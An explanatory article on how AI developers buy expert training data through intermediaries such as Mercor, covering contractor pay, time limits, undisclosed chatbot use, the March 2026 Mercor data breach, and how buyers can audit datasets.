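AI developers buy much of their expert data from intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, which find the specialists, run the projects and deliver the results. The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation of this trade, and most of them asked for pseudonyms. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, is a version of that investigation.

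One of the workers, Katya, had moved into marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. An advertisement from another recruiter led her to Mercor, where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. They also wrote an ideal answer to each question and a rubric describing what made it ideal, then sent everything to reviewers. Other contractors grade the rubrics or write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer in the style of a chatbot.

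Some projects simulate a whole workplace. Lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more files on a question such as whether a mining company should go into data centres. Another team uses the files to write tasks that a model fails, and rubrics for those tasks.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. Mercor's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to the Turkish news site bianet. Paying $4 million a day comes to about $1.5 billion a year, so contractors seem to receive roughly three quarters of what clients pay. Handshake, a job site that moved into training data, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in April, according to Human Resources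 Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

### Advertised and average pay

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists some of the highest advertised rates alongside Mercor's own figures for typical pay.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Partners in venture capital firms (Surge AI) | up to $1,000 |
| Management consultants and investment bankers (Surge AI) | $300 to $500 |
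| Psychiatry expert (Mercor) | up to $350 |
| Chemists with advanced degrees (Alignerr) | up to $200 |
| Average for Mercor's jobs | about $105 |
| General tasks, such as reviewing AI search results (Mercor) | about $50 |

The top rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, or about $133 each, which comes to $930 a week. That would pay for about nine hours of work a week at the average rate, or 19 hours at the rate for general tasks, so the typical contractor works far less than full time.

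Hourly rates also leave out unpaid waiting. Victoria, a communications expert who spoke to bianet, had been billing 20 hours a week for one project. In her last two weeks she got three hours of work in total and spent much of the rest of her time refreshing the screen in case a task appeared.

High pay doesn't guarantee better data, though it may attract people with rare skills. The physicians who corrected rubrics for *ClinAlign* earned $24 an hour, less than half of Mercor's rate for general tasks, but their corrections raised the model's HealthBench score.

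### Shrinking time limits

*Human Resources Director* cites a Guardian report about a woman who rated answers from Google's AI products. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words at a time, and her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. If reading took two minutes and looking up each claim took three, she could check nine claims in 30 minutes but only four in 15. She would then probably miss an error in the seventh claim, however much she knew about the subject.

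Almost every worker in the 凤凰网 report described projects that gradually required more work in less time for less money. A retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. When Katya joined a project much like her first, she earned $8 an hour less and also had to write questions that the model would get wrong.

Withholding pay for tasks that run over time makes careful work even less attractive. Victoria's client cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for those that ran over. If a task pays $100 with a one-hour limit and a proper check takes 70 minutes, a specialist earns $100 by cutting the check short but nothing by finishing it.

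These accounts are all workers' testimony, and none measures the effect on the data. The closest measurement comes from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment, in which annotators' comparisons were far more useful when they looked things up. A time limit too short for this research could remove much of the benefit.

Some cuts to time limits may do no harm, since people get faster with practice and the first limit may have been generous. An intermediary could test this by randomly assigning different limits to the same tasks, then having other specialists grade the results without knowing which limit applied.

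Strict limits also distort the records buyers might use to check work. Chris, a television writer, feared that Mercor would drop him for being slow. He switched off Insightful, the software that monitored his computer, while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid after his time ran out, so the log showed less time than he had spent. The retail specialist also switched Insightful off, but to get help from chatbots. A buyer who looked only at the log could confuse his extra work with her use of chatbots.

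### Sudden cancellations and new recruits

Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it some days later. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, told bianet that he had worked on a project for two years when his team of 30 learned by email that it was over.

A cancellation can also waste what the team has learned about the task. In the restaurant-review study, for example, the two annotators of the test sentences agreed more closely after discussing their disagreements. Contractors who move to another project take any shared understanding of this kind with them, and their replacements have to develop it again.

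Victoria's project tripled its workforce while the guidelines kept changing, and she says team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Under these conditions, one dataset can contain judgements made to different standards. But her account includes no agreement scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The studies that bianet cites link unpredictable work and electronic monitoring to workers' distress, but they don't examine data quality.

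Scarce work can also affect whose judgement ends up in the data. In Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and people dropped whatever they were doing to claim them. A surgeon who is operating can't do that, so a project that recruits 50 surgeons may get most of its data from the few who are free at short notice.

### Work for an unnamed client

Katya's managers referred to their customer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. Even contractors who work out who the client is may not tell their colleagues. On her second project, Katya judged a chatbot's tone, among other things, in conversations with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising English. Correcting every small mistake may be right for a language tutor but irritating in a general assistant, so a rater needs to know which one the client is building.

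Instructions that don't match the intended use can spoil the data, as probably happened when NVIDIA told its software engineers to judge style as well as whether code worked. Contractors who don't know the intended use are less likely to notice the mismatch.

Clients have good reasons for some secrecy. They don't want competitors to learn their plans, and raters who know which company's model wrote an answer may favour that answer. But a client can keep its name secret and still explain what the product is for.

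### Interviews with an AI system

Applicants to these platforms typically start with an AI-run video interview. According to bianet, such systems assess the technical depth of the answers and analyse speech, including pacing and filler words. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. This is evidence that many people apply, but not that the interview selects the best of them.

Applicants with doctorates complain on Reddit that they can't see why some people are accepted and others aren't, though rejected applicants are not impartial. Katya found that the interviewer asked specific questions about her résumé. A system that rewards fluent speech might still reject an excellent cardiologist who stammers or is speaking her third language.

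An intermediary could test its interview by comparing people's scores with the accuracy of their later work. It would also have to hire some people with low scores to find out how well they do. Giving applicants a sample of the actual task tests them more directly, and OpenAI screened the contractors for InstructGPT this way.

### Undisclosed use of AI

When her time limit was shortened, the retail specialist in the 凤凰网 report pasted her question into Copilot and ChatGPT and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the new version sounded machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human. Her client presumably wanted problems that come up in retail work and that models can't solve, but it received a question based on a chatbot's guess about what chatbots find hard.

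The data companies all forbid contractors to use AI because they are concerned about *model collapse*, in which models get worse as they train on text from other models. Their employees describe filtering out machine-written material as a constant battle. The companies defend monitoring software as necessary for recording hours and catching cheats.

But machine-written material isn't always harmful, as the rubrics GPT-5.1 wrote from physicians' principles for *ClinAlign* show. The buyer's more immediate problem is paying for human judgement and not getting it. If the physicians in that experiment had approved GPT-5.1's drafts without reading them, Lyu and colleagues would have paid for corrections and got none of the improvement that the physicians' actual corrections brought.

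Undisclosed chatbot use can also make data look more reliable than it is. Suppose two psychiatrists agree on 74% of questions when they work unaided. Each then secretly copies the same chatbot's answers on a random 60% of the questions. Both will copy on 36% of the questions, where they will always agree. If they still agree on 74% of the rest, their overall agreement rises to 83%, even though neither psychiatrist's judgment has improved.

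The workers' accounts don't show how common this is. A complete ban may be the wrong rule, because the annotators in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment did their best work when they could consult language models openly. If contractors record which items they used a model for, the buyer can check those items separately, but contractors won't disclose this if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

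### Training a replacement

Some contractors take this work because AI has already replaced them. Chris wrote episodes of a television programme until the company began drafting them with ChatGPT. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told another contractor that the job was like being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, said the models stopped needing her corrections within about a week, according to the publication Human Resources Director. She has since moved to sales.

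Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains models when her practice is quiet, finds the work rewarding and doesn't believe AI will replace lawyers, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

These stories suggest that the work appeals most to people who have lost income or have time to spare. Specialists who lose their jobs are still experts, but those who have left practice may miss recent changes in their fields. People who refuse to train a possible replacement don't appear in the data. Researchers would have to compare contractors with other members of their professions to find out whether this skews the results, and none of these reports does so.

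Experts might also hold back their most valuable knowledge. No worker in these reports describes doing so, though few would admit it. An individual who held back would gain little and might lose the work, because another of Mercor's 30,000 contractors could supply the same knowledge. Several of the workers instead put in extra effort to keep their places. Exhaustion is probably a bigger danger to the data than experts deliberately withholding what they know.

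Intermediaries have their own conflict of interest. Human Resources Director points out that they need their clients' models to improve, to show that the data works, but also to remain imperfect, so that clients keep buying it.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor. To steal login credentials, a group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free tool for connecting software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to the Fortune report *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told affected experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information.

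The amount of data the hackers took is disputed. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor soon faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor called the claims in the lawsuits speculative.

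The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites a complaint alleging that the breach affected more than 40,000 people. Mercor (2026) announced when it finished its investigation in June that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. Both descriptions could be accurate, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. However, Mercor counts experts loosely, since it pays only about 30,000 people.

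Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated the breach but kept its projects going, and Anthropic declined to comment. In June, Mercor announced that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. This claim appears to conflict with Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta has ended its work with Mercor.

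Intermediaries are attractive targets because they work for several competing developers. The Next Web explains that a single break-in could reveal how each developer selects data, instructs raters and trains its models. A stolen rubric would give a competitor the results of many hours of specialists' work. If the rubric also served as a test, someone could train a model on it and get a high score that was a poor measure of the model's ability. Mercor maintains that the damage to customers was very limited because many of them run their projects on their own platforms.

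Developers also worry about who owns their suppliers. OpenAI phased out its work with Scale AI days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale, although OpenAI had already begun to reduce that work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

The breach could make it harder to recruit specialists. People can't change their faces as they would a stolen password, and screenshots of a lawyer's computer might include her clients' documents. Monitoring software helps an intermediary detect hidden AI use, but it also accumulates private information worth stealing.

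### How to judge a dataset

Buyers can ask an intermediary for the following records, and outside auditors would need the same ones.

| Record | What it should contain | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Verified qualifications, recent practice, and the number of items each person completed | A few people with little relevant experience may have done most of the work |
| Instructions | Every version, with dates, and what contractors knew about the purpose | The standard may have changed partway through |
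| Time per item | The limit, the time each item took, and the rule for late work | Contractors may have worked with the timer off |
| Agreement | The original ratings, before anyone discussed or removed them | Filtering or a shared chatbot can raise the figure |
| Model use | The rules, and the items on which contractors used a model | A strict ban may discourage honest answers |

A buyer should also ask where the material came from. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. According to The Lowdown Blog, Mercor says its contract covers a worker's own writing or code only if the worker chooses to use it in a project. That doesn't solve the problem if a consultant uses a template that belongs to her employer.

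All these records can mislead, so the buyer should also check the work itself. It could have independent specialists redo 200 randomly chosen items, giving them plenty of time and hiding the original answers. If they found mistakes in 10% of the items, the error rate for the whole dataset would probably be between 6% and 15%. At an hour per item and $105 an hour, the check would cost $21,000, about 4% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the price of a smaller data contract.

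The buyer can estimate hidden AI use by including questions that a popular chatbot is known to get wrong in a particular way. Suppose specialists working unaided make the same mistake 5% of the time, but it appears in 24% of the answers the buyer receives. If people who use the chatbot copy its answer unchanged, about 20% of the answers came from it, since 20% plus 5% of the remaining 80% makes 24%. This method doesn't require recording anyone's screen, but the estimate will be too low if people edit what they copy.
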